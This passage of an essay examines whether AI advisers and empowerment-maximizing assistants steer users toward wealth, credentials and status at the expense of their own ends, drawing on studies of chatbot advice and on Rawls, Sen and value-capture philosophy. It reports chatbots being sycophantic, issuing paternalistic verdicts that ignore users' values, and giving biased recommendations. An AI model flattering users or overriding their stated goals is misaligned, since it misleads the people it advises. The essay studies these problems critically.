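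These figures cover only Claude's users, and transcripts don't show what people did afterwards. But *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people who talked to an AI system for 20 minutes reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when the reasons for it were bad.

As far as outsiders know, no company trains these chatbots to maximize their users' empowerment. Their advice can therefore show whether AI systems push people toward money, degrees and status, but not whether an empowerment objective would cause this. Their advice is still relevant because researchers build some empowerment-maximizing assistants from language models, as Ellis and colleagues did with their coding assistant. A careers assistant built this way would start with any biases the language model already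 had.

### A lifetime of following the advice

The most detailed evidence is about money. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated people who follow the advice of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, every year of their adult lives. The researchers first had 1,000 US adults write prompts describing their finances and asking how much to spend in the coming year and how to invest. They then created 1,000 simulated people who start at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. These simulated people get raises, lose jobs, and gain or lose on their investments at random, at rates that match American data.

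Every year, each simulated person sends GPT-5.2 a prompt from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, with the simulated person's own figures filled in. GPT-5.2 answers in at most 200 words, and a smaller model converts the answer into dollar amounts to spend, save and invest. Random events then determine what the person has a year later.

More than a fifth of the survey respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Nearly all the simulated people had more than that by age 30, and they typically retired with over $1 million. Keeping money within easy reach, usually as an emergency fund, came up in 84% of GPT-5.2's answers, although only 6% of respondents had mentioned it.

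Following the advice would bring most respondents closer to what economists recommend. Under standard life cycle theory, which deals with how to spread spending over a lifetime, people should build a reserve, hold a broad mix of shares and reduce their shareholdings later in life. For people who save less than they would like, such advice may simply correct short-sightedness.

But only consumption has value in the theory, and the simulated people decide only how much to spend and where to invest the rest. They never choose between a job and something they would rather do. Money Ana gave to her choir would count as spending, but if she turned down paid work to lead the choir, only the lost income would count. Agreement with the theory is therefore weak evidence that the advice serves ends that take time rather than money.

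To measure how patient the advice was, Choukhmane and colleagues looked for an ideal planner who would build up similar savings and investments. The best match had a discount factor of 1.034 a year, above the usual maximum of 1, which means the planner values spending more the later it comes. This planner gives a standard of living thirty years from now about 2.7 times the weight of the same standard today. Advice from GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, implied a factor of 1.032, and advice from Google's Gemini 3 Flash implied 1.054.

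A patient assistant that maximized empowerment would also favour saving over spending, as Jacob Cannell conceded. But the discount factor describes an imaginary planner who would act the same way as GPT-5.2, and nothing suggests that GPT-5.2 calculates with such a number.

The retirement advice is more revealing, because retirement is what most people save for. Over 98% of GPT-5.2's recommended withdrawals were 4% of the person's assets or less. Almost none of the ideal planners withdrew less than 4%, even with the very high discount factor that best matched the rest of the advice. A 65-year-old with $1 million who withdraws 4% of the balance each year, and earns 3% after inflation on the rest, will still have about $755,000 at 90. An assistant that valued money only for the options it gives would recommend something similar. But real retirees may also hold money back for nursing care or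 their children, which the simulation doesn't cover.

Job losses produced a similar result. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half. Following GPT-5.2's advice, they cut their spending by about as much, even if they had enough savings to cover the gap. They hardly used the emergency funds they had built on the model's advice.

More detailed prompts improved the advice. Choukhmane and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a structured prompt with all the relevant facts about the person's finances and instructions to act as a professional adviser trained in life cycle planning. The implied discount factor fell to 0.990. The simulated people spent more of their savings in retirement and cut their spending less after losing a job.

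GPT-5.2 varied its saving advice with people's circumstances and goals. When prompts mentioned financial hardship, it recommended a saving rate about 10 percentage points lower than for otherwise similar people. In one example, a 25-year-old wrote that they found it hard to justify spending and wanted to go out more without sacrificing their savings. The advice for the matching simulated person, a 26-year-old, included an emergency fund and automatic investing, but also put $300 to $600 a month into a separate account labelled "FUN", to be spent or saved for a bigger experience. The advice still amounted to saving $17,845 that year, about 29% of take-home pay. That is a lot for someone who wants to enjoy life more, but an assistant that only preserved options would have no reason to set aside money for fun.

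### Careers and relationships

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, studied choices in which money was at most one consideration. They used 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, one about careers, one about friendship, one focused on men and one on women. Each dilemma had two options with their costs and benefits. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped these values under four headings: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection. In one dilemma, the main value was fulfillment for moving to a city and stability for staying in a small town.

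GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then picked one option in each dilemma. For each value, Chen and colleagues calculated how often it won against each of the other three and averaged the results. Connection won least often in all three models. Growth won more often than security, but the difference between growth and achievement was not statistically significant in any model. The preference for growth over connection was significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and forum.

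Connection here means loyalty to and care for other people, not useful contacts. Its low score fits the worry about particular ends, because a measure of general power gives little weight to devotion to one particular friend or partner. The success of growth fits less well. In the careers forum, the most common conflict was between stability and growth, so a model that favours growth will sometimes tell people to give up a steady job. An adviser that simply pursued money would often tell them to keep it. But growth could bring more options later, for example through new skills, so the model may still lean toward options.

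The models' preferences also varied with the subject. They favored security more often, and growth less often, in the women's forum than in the careers forum. This is some evidence that the models don't apply a single ranking to everyone.

It is also unclear whether the models should have chosen connection more often. People probably don't ask strangers about friendships that are going well. The most common conflict in the friendship forum was between security and connection, and choosing security there may mean leaving a friend who treats the person badly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one option can serve several values at once, and that the models might behave differently if they did not have to choose between two options.

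Conversations with chatbots can also affect what people value, which was Charlie Steiner's worry about empowering AI. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), Rahman, Sadek and Desai gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas that other people had posted online. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the person who had posted it, then rated how closely they themselves resembled people with various values. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The chatbots had instructions to support participants' reasoning without promoting any values or recommending a choice.

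Compared with the readers, the people who chatted shifted their priorities toward personal interests and away from social ones by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot. The shift came mainly from a rise in self-enhancement, a category that covers achievement and power. The difference had disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone worked on without AI.

Rahman and colleagues did not analyse the narrower values within self-enhancement separately, so the study can't show whether people came to care more about wealth in particular. Concern for others fell in relative priority, but participants did not report much less of it. Their ratings on most of those questions stayed about the same while their average rating across all values rose. The people who chatted also spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma, and the extra time to think may explain part of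 the shift.

Putting personal interests first does not always mean choosing money or credentials. In one of the dilemmas, it did mean taking a better-paid, more senior job in another city over staying where the person's partner wanted to live. In another, an 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. A shift toward personal interests would favour personal training over the prestigious degree.

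A short, neutral chat can therefore change people's priorities while they are making a decision. Even if the effect fades within minutes, it could matter to someone who accepts a job in that time. The experiment doesn't show that repeated chats cause lasting change, and none of the participants was making a decision about their own life.

### Famous universities and degrees in AI

The best-known concern about chatbots' education advice is that they favour famous universities. *Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) asked three small open models to recommend universities to 360 invented students from 40 countries. The students differed in gender and economic class, and all wanted master's programmes that were likely to accept them. Between 52% and 80% of the recommended universities were in the United States or the United Kingdom. These models are much weaker than the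 chatbots most people use now.

The prestige of the universities that chatbots recommended depended heavily on the student. Shailya and colleagues scored each university's reputation from 0 to 1 according to its place in a world ranking. One of the models, Mistral, averaged 0.96 (a ranking of about 44) for students with a "high-class" financial background and 0.57 (about 513) for those with a "low-class" one. It therefore did not push the same credential on everyone. The model may have been adjusting for what students could afford, although Shailya and colleagues point out that scholarships can put leading universities within reach of poorer students.

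The models also recommended many social policy programmes to women and transgender students, even when the prompt emphasized a strong background in engineering. They ignored what the students had told them, but they did so in favour of a field that usually pays less than engineering.

In *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities* (2024), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini invented 432 profiles of people in professional jobs, and 72.45% of the profiles included a degree from Stanford, MIT, Berkeley or Harvard, compared with 8.56% in real LinkedIn data. The models were inventing employees, not telling students where to apply, although *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) cites the 72.45% as a share of suggestions.

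In Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache's own experiments, four models scored otherwise identical candidates for scholarships, jobs, loans and grants from 0 to 10. Candidates from MIT scored about 0.3 points higher on average than candidates from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. The difference is small, but if employers and funders use such models to screen applicants, a prestigious degree will become slightly more useful, whatever the applicant wants to do. A chatbot that recommended such a degree as generally useful would then be correct on that point.

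The advice chatbots give most consistently about education is to study artificial intelligence. For *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus asked 11 more recent models for the five best options in investment, study, careers and startups. AI appeared in 75% of the lists overall, in nearly every list of things to study and in 61% of the career lists. When it appeared, it was usually ranked first.

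The wording of the questions explains some of this. All 100 prompts asked for the current top, best or most promising options, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite concurrent work that found such wording makes models recommend AI more often. The prompts also included nothing about the person asking, so the models were not ignoring any goal that person had stated.

The models also overestimated salaries in AI, by 11.0% compared with 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. Replacing an ordinary job title with an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10%, even though the AI jobs in these pairs actually paid only 2.7% more. Suppose an AI job pays $95,000 and another job pays $100,000. With average errors, a model would estimate about $105,500 for the AI job and $103,500 for the other. A chatbot that ranked jobs purely by pay would therefore direct some people to the worse-paid job. The bias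 toward AI makes advice more uniform, but it doesn't reliably make people richer.

### Other explanations for the advice

The savings advice comes closest to the feared push toward wealth, but much of it looks like ordinary personal finance writing. The 4% limit on withdrawals is a well-known rule among financial advisers, and 31% of the saving rates GPT-5.2 recommended were multiples of 10%. A system calculating how to maximize someone's options would have no reason to arrive at round numbers so often. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that training text may also explain the pull toward AI, since public discussion constantly associates AI with growth and innovation. They suggest two other possible contributors: developers' instructions telling chatbots that they are AI assistants, and training that rewards ambitious-sounding answers.

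Ordinary caution would lead to similar savings advice. Running out of money is usually worse than having some left over, so a cautious adviser recommends a large reserve. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) gives training on human ratings as a plausible reason why chatbots hedge and try to avoid harm when they give advice. But caution doesn't explain why models favored growth over security in the Reddit dilemmas, where they had to choose an option without comment and so couldn't hedge.

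Choukhmane and colleagues suggest a form of paternalism as another possible explanation. People tend to save less than an adviser tells them to, so a target that is too high may lead them to save about the right amount. Researchers could test this by adding to the prompt a promise from the user to follow the advice exactly. If the recommended savings stayed the same, this explanation would lose support.

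*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, describes a blunter paternalism. In one group of conversations, the assistant told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, careers and dating without referring to their own values. Users repeatedly asked for its approval and often accepted its verdicts. An assistant like this could talk Ana out of leading the choir even if it had no preference for money, because it wouldn't consider how much the choir matters to her.

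How people ask affects the advice too. Choukhmane and colleagues told their respondents to write about spending and investing, so naturally the answers were about money. The prompts were also short, averaging 43 words on the respondent's finances and 27 on each of the two questions, which left little room to explain interests other than money.

Even small differences in the prompts changed the advice. GPT-5.2 recommended that women put a smaller percentage of their savings in diversified shares than it recommended for men. Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. About two thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women had written, and the rest came from the added sentence.

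In several of these studies, the chatbots also could not find out what the person wanted. The models in the Reddit study could reply only with the option they chose, and those that Trabelsi and colleagues tested could only list five items. GPT-5.2 could have asked the simulated savers a question, but nobody would have answered it. Someone using a chatbot in everyday life can explain more, so the studies may make advice look more uniform than it usually is.

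Sycophancy, or excessive agreeableness, also works against uniform advice. Anthropic found it in 9% of Claude's advice conversations, and in 18% of those in which the user pushed back. If Ana were determined to save the choir, a sycophantic chatbot would tend to encourage her, however much the city job paid.

In conversations about relationships, the rate was 25%. Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong based only on the user's account. Other models may do the same, which could partly explain why connection did so badly in the Reddit dilemmas, where the models also had only one side of the story.

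### A test with an unusual end

None of these studies varied the person's ultimate goals while keeping the rest of their situation the same. Doing so would show whether chatbots recommend money and credentials whatever the person's goals are, or only when they don't know those goals.

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot whether to take the city job or stay in the village, and says she wants the choir to survive more than anything else. In some prompts, she adds that the choir will close unless she stays to lead it, so she should stay. In others, she adds that someone else can lead the choir but it will close unless she earns enough to pay for its hall, so she should take the job.

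Researchers would also need a more common goal for comparison, such as the health of Ana's daughter, who might need Ana at home or need expensive treatment. The table shows invented results for one chatbot.

| What Ana wants most | Chatbot recommends the job when she is needed at home | Chatbot recommends the job when money is needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her daughter's health | 10% | 90% | 80 points |
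| The choir's survival | 65% | 85% | 20 points |

This chatbot adjusts its advice for a common goal but largely ignores an unusual one. Its mistakes about the choir also favor money. It wrongly recommends the job 65% of the time when the choir needs Ana, but wrongly tells her to stay only 15% of the time when the choir needs money. If it only had trouble understanding choirs, it would make the two mistakes about equally often. If the difference for the choir were also 80 points, Ana could override the usual advice about money by saying what she wants.

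Some prompts could separate a preference for money from caution by describing the city job as well paid but insecure and offering Ana a secure but modestly paid job in the village. The choir would survive whichever job she took. A cautious chatbot would recommend the village job, while one that favoured higher pay would recommend the city job.

A chatbot's advice can change when a person says what they want without meeting that request any better. When Shailya and colleagues asked for regionally accessible universities, the average reputation of the recommended universities fell sharply for all three models. But Mistral's recommendations were no closer to the students' home countries on average than before.

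Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, describe a method that could help detect whether an assistant steers users toward wealth, credentials and status. They gave 18 models 230 invented requests for advice, on subjects including money, careers and education. Raters imagined each answer without the sentences that only offered comfort, and judged whether the rest would still help the user reach their stated goal. In one illustration, a user has just lost their job and has two months of savings. An answer that mostly tells them they are not alone would fail, because they need to hear about unemployment benefits and health insurance.

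In Ariel and Laban's benchmark, when a real obstacle blocked the user's goal, comfort displaced practical help in 0% to 38% of answers, depending on the model. More capable models generally did better. The benchmark concerns reassurance rather than wealth, but raters could judge Ana's answers similarly. They would remove every sentence about the general benefits of money, qualifications or contacts, then check whether the rest would help to keep the choir going. An answer would fail if it discussed salary for three paragraphs and then only wished the choir well.

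The same test could help trace where a lean toward money comes from. Ariel and Laban compared versions of the open model OLMo-2 from successive stages of training. For users who were distressed and also faced a real obstacle, the failure rate fell from 52% to 14% after a stage of training on preferences between answers. A lean toward money probably came from the training text if it was already present in a model that had learned only from text, and from the preferences if it appeared only after training on them.

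Some prompts should leave out the choir, because many people won't think to mention what they care about most. Researchers could record how often the chatbot responds to these prompts by asking Ana what she wants before it recommends the job.

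## What a person's own ends can lose

Many of the chatbots that recommended large savings or a degree in AI had no way to find out what the person cared about most. This can do harm because, according to the argument's fourth premise, money and degrees serve some aims better than others, and someone pushed toward such goods will lose some of the particular things they care about.

Philosophers debated a similar question in the 1970s. They asked whether a society's institutions can distribute money and opportunities, assuming everyone wants more of both, without favouring some ways of living over others.

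### Goods that everyone is presumed to want

Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, asked which rules for sharing the benefits of cooperation people would agree on behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own class, talents or idea of a good life. Without that knowledge, they can't pick the rules that best serve their own aims. Rawls instead has them all aim for more primary goods, which help with any plan of life: rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social conditions that support self-respect.

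An empowerment-maximizing assistant is in a similar position, and Jacob Cannell's case for such assistants starts from nearly the same assumption as Rawls's list. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell asks "who would not like more wealth, health, and power?", leaving aside the stigma that some cultures attach to these things.

In *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Kis (2002) sets out what Rawls has to assume about primary goods. They must be useful to everyone, and no one can have an idea of a good life that conflicts with having more of them strongly enough to outweigh the wish for more. If some people did, those behind the veil couldn't be sure that more was better for them. They would also have to agree on the best mix of these goods, because a society that produces more income may offer some people less support for their self-respect.

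Two philosophers challenged this assumption in 1973. In *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods*, Adina Schwartz argued that someone who came out from behind the veil of ignorance and found she was a socialist could not accept a society built on the preference for more wealth. In *Rawls on Justice*, Thomas Nagel argued that the idea of primary goods favours individualists. According to Piper's summary in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Nagel's point is that some ideas of a good life depend on how people are connected to each other, and people who hold them may end up committed to social arrangements that violate their deepest convictions.

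Ana's choir fits Nagel's description. Money pays for the hall, but however much she has, she also needs about twenty other people who want to sing on Thursdays.

The philosopher Will Kymlicka defended Rawls on this point. He argued that if a communal way of life is hard to keep up because few people join it, that reflects what they have freely judged it to be worth. Kis replies that a communal way of life can collapse even if no one judged it worthless. In one of Kis's scenarios, people who normally share their surplus with neighbours sell some of it instead. Each treats this as an exception and expects the neighbours to keep sharing. When most people do this, those who run short have to borrow, and the sharing stops for good.

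Assistants could produce the same result in a village. Suppose a choir has twenty singers and needs sixteen to rehearse properly, and each singer's assistant recommends working paid overtime on one Thursday in four, when the choir rehearses. If one singer follows this advice, at least nineteen can still attend. If all twenty follow it, an average of fifteen attend, which is too few. An assistant that considered only its own user's absences would predict almost no effect on the choir.

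### What carries over to a helper for one person

Rawls answered the critics in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975). He argued that his theory has to be fair to persons but need not make every way of life equally easy. In his view, people need liberties, opportunities and some income to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life, and it is not unjust if those goods suit some ideas better than others. He also revised *A Theory of Justice* in response to criticism, including its account of what primary goods are and what justifies them.

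This reply is reasonable for someone designing a constitution, but much weaker for an assistant that works for Ana alone. Kis suggests that Rawls hid people's aims behind the veil so that those with popular aims couldn't impose rules that favoured them. Ana's assistant has no rival aims to be fair to, so it has no similar reason to ignore hers. Fairness would matter if one assistant had to divide its time among a whole village, but it would then concern how much help each villager gets. The assistant could still spend Ana's share on the choir.

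Rawls's goods are also easier to refuse. In the 1971 book, Rawls accepted that some people might not want more of them, for religious or other reasons, and pointed out that nobody would have to take more. An assistant that arranges someone's options and advice to raise their power score makes refusing harder, because each new piece of advice steers them toward more power.

Rawls also did not propose to give each person as much as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the second of his two principles as securing a guaranteed minimum of all-purpose means. He gave basic liberties strict priority, so no gain in income can make up for losing one. A single power score has no level that counts as enough, unless the model includes nothing more for power to achieve, and a large enough gain in one place can outweigh any loss in another.

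So Nagel's objection applies to the assistant, and Rawls's reply to it mostly doesn't.

### The same money in different hands

Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, raised a different problem with primary goods. He considered a physically disabled person who has the same income, rights and opportunities as everyone else but can't get around as they can. Judged by primary goods, this person lacks nothing. If he has a cheerful temperament, he may also be as happy as others, so a measure of happiness wouldn't register the problem either.

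Sen thought both measures missed what people can do with their goods. The same goods enable some people to do much more than others, depending on their health, climate, location, working conditions, temperament and body size. Sen accused Rawls's framework of "fetishism" because it treats the goods themselves as the advantage. Sen proposed looking instead at basic capabilities, such as being able to move about, eat adequately, have clothes and shelter, and take part in the life of the community.

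This criticism applies fully to an assistant that measures power by a person's bank balance. It applies less to goal-attainment power, which has no separate term for what a person owns. But an assistant that maximizes goal-attainment power has to estimate what the person can achieve, and it may base that estimate on what people in general can do with a given sum. Suppose $10,000 buys Ana a car that gets her to the city, while another singer, who uses a wheelchair, needs an adapted van for $30,000. An assistant that assumed $10,000 was enough for both would probably advise him to save too little, and correcting the mistake would lead it to push him harder toward money.

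Sen admitted that comparing two people's basic capabilities requires deciding how much each capability counts, and he expected the answer to depend partly on a society's conventions. This is less of a problem for a helper with one user, because it only needs to know how much singing counts compared with travel for Ana, not for people in general. Giving all her goals equal weight discards this information about relative importance, which Sen's approach lacked.

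### Ends that can't wait

Getting money, a degree or useful contacts takes time, and some ends have deadlines. Suppose Ana's father is seriously ill and has a one-in-four chance of dying in any given year. If she starts a four-year degree so that she can pay for better care, he has a 32% chance of being alive when she graduates. An accurate model would therefore lower her attainment for the goal of helping him. But helping him is only one goal in ten or a hundred, and a four-year wait does little damage to nearly all the others.

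The discount factor can't fix this, because the same number has to cover both ends that can wait decades and urgent ones. A factor of 0.7 a year, which makes a result in four years count 24% as much as the same result now, would roughly fit Ana's situation with her father, but it would also lead the assistant to neglect her pension.

If the assistant can find a grant that pays for home care, there is no conflict. Otherwise, what the person loses depends on what they would have done with that time. Someone who studies for four years may give up nothing they care about if they start at 19, but a great deal if they start at 45, when their children are at home or their parents are dying.

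### Ends that consist in giving up options

Some people also reduce their own options on purpose. Stephen Zhao gives two examples, a tourist in a deep-sea submarine and a protester tied to a tree. The tourist puts up with being sealed in to see the deep sea, and would be glad of an easy way out. The protester, however, needs to be stuck, because her inability to step aside is what stops the loggers from cutting the tree down. A helper that kept loosening the ropes would ruin the protest.

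Cannell's reply to Zhao treats the submarine trip as another conversion of one kind of power into another. The tourist spends money and gains knowledge and a good story, which are useful in company. Earlier in the same exchange, though, Cannell had grouped the trip with an expensive meal, as a short-term pleasure that reduces long-term power. Both descriptions are plausible, which weakens the reply. Almost everything people do leaves them with a story or some experience, so showing that the trip is worthwhile on the assistant's own terms requires showing that the tourist gains about as much power as they give up.

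The conversion reply handles the protester's case surprisingly well, up to a point. While she is free, she can walk wherever she likes, but the tree comes down whatever she does. If she chains herself to it and keeps the key, she decides whether the tree stands, though she can't go anywhere while chained. A measure of power whose model included the loggers would count that decision as a gain of one bit, to be weighed against her loss of control over where she goes. But if the loggers know she has the key, they may wait for her to get cold and unlock herself. Throwing the key away makes the protest more likely to succeed, but her score falls because she has nothing left to decide.

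A promise to care for a parent is a harder test and a more common situation. Suppose Ana has promised her father that she will look after him herself, at home, for as long as he lives. Cannell could point out that, in return, her neighbours trust her more, her relatives owe her favours, and she learns how to nurse someone.

An example with invented numbers shows how large these gains would have to be. Suppose that if Ana keeps her promise, her attainment is 0.9 for the goal of caring for her father herself and 0.3 for each of nine other goals. If she moves him to a good nursing home, it is 0 for that goal and 0.5 for each of the others. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, the sum of squares is 1.62 for keeping the promise and 2.25 for breaking it. To close the gap, the trust, favours and skills would have to raise her attainment for each of the nine other goals from 0.3 to 0.4. A good reputation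 could conceivably do that in a close-knit village, but it is a lot to expect.

Now suppose her father has dementia and has forgotten the promise, she has no other relatives, and nobody else ever heard about it. Keeping the promise would then gain her much less power. Few people would conclude that she is now free to move him out, and some would think she is more bound by the promise because he can no longer hold her to it. So even when keeping a promise does bring her power, that isn't why she keeps it. An assistant that supported her promises only for the power they bring would have little reason to support one that nobody else remembers.

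A better defence of the assistant, which Cannell didn't use, is that a promise gives power to the person who receives it. Her father could turn down a place in a nursing home because he could rely on her, so an assistant that counted his power as well as hers might have a reason to support the promise. But this defence only works while he can still make plans, and he most needs her to keep the promise once he can't.

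### When the means become the aim

So far Ana has kept the same ends but lost some of her chances of achieving them. She could also come to care about the means instead. Psychologists can produce a mild form of this in a few minutes.

In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee, Yu and colleagues (2003) studied what they call a medium, which is a token, such as points or money, that people get as the immediate reward for effort. It has no value of its own, but people can trade it for something they want. In one experiment, students could work six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task. Other students had the same choice, except that the six-minute task earned 60 points and the seven-minute task earned 100. They could trade 50 to 99 points for the vanilla or 100 points for the pistachio. More than half of these students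 chose the longer task.

The points didn't change what the students could get or how long they would have to work for it. But 100 looks better than 60, which Hsee and colleagues call an illusion of advantage. They also found that a medium can make an uncertain reward look certain, and can make extra effort seem to keep bringing the same benefit when the actual benefit is tailing off. That last illusion is the most relevant to money. Someone who has most of what money can usefully buy them will still see each extra thousand dollars as the same size as the one before.

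People can also misjudge the value of money. Spiller and Ariely (2020) note that people respond to the face value of prices and wages even when real values stay the same. A 5% raise when prices rise 4% can feel better than a 2% raise when prices are stable, although it buys less.

These experiments don't show that people stop caring about what they wanted. Presumably most of the students still preferred vanilla. The points were also worthless after the experiment, so the extra 40 got students nothing but a different flavour. But money that Ana doesn't need now will still be useful later, so a person who seems to be maximizing money for no reason may be saving sensibly.

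People also differ in how strongly tokens affect them. Hsieh (2013), in *Means versus Ends*, found that reward points had more influence on people who believe that things can change than on people who believe they are fixed. Advertising that emphasized the final reward did not make the first group less susceptible, but advertising that emphasized the points made the second group more susceptible. If this holds for assistants too, reminding users what the money is for may help less than hoped, and showing them a running total may do harm.

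The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change, called value capture. A person has rich and subtle values, or is still developing them. They then enter a setting that presents a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and they start using it to decide what to do. Someone buys a step counter to feel healthier and ends up caring about the step count. A student who goes to law school to work for justice starts making choices based on the rankings.

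Nguyen worries partly that numbers leave things out, but also that an institution designs its measure to suit everybody, so a person who adopts it gives up the work of fitting their values to their own life. The students with the ice cream could have noticed their mistake when they ate the pistachio, but someone whose values have been replaced may look back and find nothing wrong, because things have gone well by the new standard.

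Goal-attainment power would make an effective measure of this kind because it is a single number, means the same thing for everyone, and sounds like something a sensible person should want more of. If Ana's assistant showed her a monthly score and explained that the choir was lowering it by a bit, she might begin to see her Thursdays as a loss. An assistant that didn't show her the score would carry less of this risk, although its advice could have the same effect more slowly. Charlie Steiner fears that an empowering AI would give everyone the same aim, which would amount to universal value capture.

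Nguyen's cases of value capture are recognizable, but they don't show how often it happens. Rahman and colleagues found a shift in values after chatbot use, but it was short-lived, and a lasting change would presumably take months or years of use.

### Wanting money more than other things

Far more evidence exists about people whose main goals already include money and status. Much of it comes from self-determination theory, a school of psychology that traces well-being to three needs: to act by one's own choice, to be good at things and to be close to other people. Its researchers call wealth, fame and image extrinsic goals, and call personal growth, close relationships, helping the community and physical health intrinsic goals.

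*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Side of the American Dream* (Bradshaw, Conigrave and colleagues, 2022) combined 105 studies with 70,110 participants. Intrinsic goals had a correlation of 0.24 with well-being and −0.11 with ill-being, which covers symptoms of distress. Extrinsic goals, across all scoring methods combined, had a correlation of 0.02 with well-being, which was not statistically significant. But when the researchers looked only at how far extrinsic goals outweighed a person's other goals, the correlation was −0.22 with well-being and 0.23 with ill-being. Each of these accounts for about 5% of the differences between people in well-being or ill-being.

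In the paper's example of the second measure, a person rates the importance of wealth, fame and image at 5, 6 and 7, and the four intrinsic goals at 4, 3, 4 and 3. The extrinsic average is 6 and the average of all seven goals is 4.57, so the extrinsic goals are 1.43 above the overall average. A second person who also averages 6 for the extrinsic goals but rates all four intrinsic goals at 7 wants money and status just as much, but their extrinsic goals are 0.57 below their overall average. The theory predicts harm only for the first person.

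With three extrinsic and four intrinsic goals, the extrinsic average minus the overall average is always four sevenths of the gap between the extrinsic and intrinsic averages. A person can therefore score high by caring a lot about money or by caring little about friends. Suppose extrinsic goals had no correlation with well-being, while intrinsic goals kept their correlation of 0.24. If the two kinds of goals had the same variance and a correlation of 0.4 with each other, the gap between them would have a correlation of −0.22 with well-being, the same as in the meta-analysis. The whole result could therefore come from people missing the benefit of intrinsic goals.

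This explanation works less well for ill-being. On the same assumptions, the gap would have a correlation of only 0.10 with ill-being, but the studies found 0.23. Extrinsic goals would need their own correlation of about 0.14 with ill-being to produce that figure. This is only a rough check, because some of the studies adjusted statistically for people's other goals instead of subtracting. Putting money and status first does seem to go with some distress beyond what comes from neglecting other things.

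Whether pursuing wealth, fame and looks causes the distress is less clear. Unhappy people may turn to money and admiration to feel better, and an insecure childhood could lead both to unhappiness and to a strong wish for wealth. Ferber, Bradshaw and colleagues (2024), in *Does the apple fall far from the tree?*, looked for the origins of these goals in parents' behavior, which could also affect children's happiness. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that these goals cause distress because people judge wealth, fame and looks by comparison, and when they get more they start comparing themselves with people who have more still. That is plausible, especially for status, but correlations between questionnaire answers can't establish it.

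The studies are about wanting money rather than having it. If an assistant finds Ana a tax refund, she has more money but the same goals, so nothing in the meta-analysis suggests that she will be worse off. The Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Goals Values and Aspirations* makes the broader claim that the content of the goals people attain, as well as those they pursue, matters for their wellness. But someone who receives money without having made it a goal has not attained a goal. The research therefore applies mainly to assistants that give advice or shape what people value, and hardly at all to those that quietly obtain things for them.

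It also divides the list of money, degrees, connections, status and health awkwardly. Money and status are extrinsic, but health and close relationships are intrinsic. Health is disputed, because some people want to be fit mainly for their looks, and in some studies it fits the extrinsic group equally well. Contacts that someone cultivates because they are useful are probably closer to status than to friendship. A degree could be either, depending on whether the student wants to learn or to have the title. An assistant that recommended exercise and evening classes to everyone would be steering them toward the same goods, and on this evidence might well make them happier.

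The fourth premise, though, is about a person's own ends, not their happiness. Ana might be happier in the city and still have lost what she cared about. And if someone's particular end is a collection of expensive watches, that goal is extrinsic, but the average well-being results for extrinsic goals are no reason to override that person.

### People with little money, and people who change

The case for a general push is strongest for people who have very little. If power in bits rises with the logarithm of income, an extra $10,000 a year adds a full bit for someone who earns $10,000, but only 0.14 bits for someone who earns $100,000. If both give up the same number of evenings to earn it, the richer person gains about a seventh as much. Money may also be what would most help the singing of someone who can't afford the bus to rehearsal. Bradshaw and colleagues cite support for the theory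 at different levels of income, but that research concerns people who put wealth ahead of other goals, and a person can need money badly without doing so.

The other defence is that people's ends change. Allen Buchanan, whose argument Kis discusses, used it to support Rawls. Our ideas of a good life can be mistaken, just as scientific theories can, so a rational person will stay open to revising them and will want the means to pursue the revised ideas. Wealth is suitable because it can serve many different ends. Cannell makes a more confident version of this argument, claiming that the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to drift.

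Ana's three options give an idea of how likely a change of mind must be for the argument to hold. If she leads the choir, her chance of success is 0.9 if she still wants the choir to survive and 0.2 if she has come to want one of the nine other things on the list. With the city job, the figures are 0.3 and 0.5. The job is the better choice only if the chance that she will change her mind is more than two thirds. That may be a fair estimate for a 19-year-old who joined last month, but it is far too high for a woman who has run the choir for twenty years. Weighting the ten goals equally sets the chance at 90% for both of them.

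Kis doubts that preparing for a change of heart is neutral, even when the change is likely. He imagines an ascetic who thinks that, with so much misery in the world, the only life worth living is to work hard and give away everything beyond bare subsistence. The ascetic accepts that he might become a hedonist. Buchanan's argument implies that he should save some money for the hedonist. But he would then have less to give away, so he would have to act against his convictions now for the sake of convictions he thinks are wrong. An assistant that maximized his power would help him earn money but object to nearly every donation.

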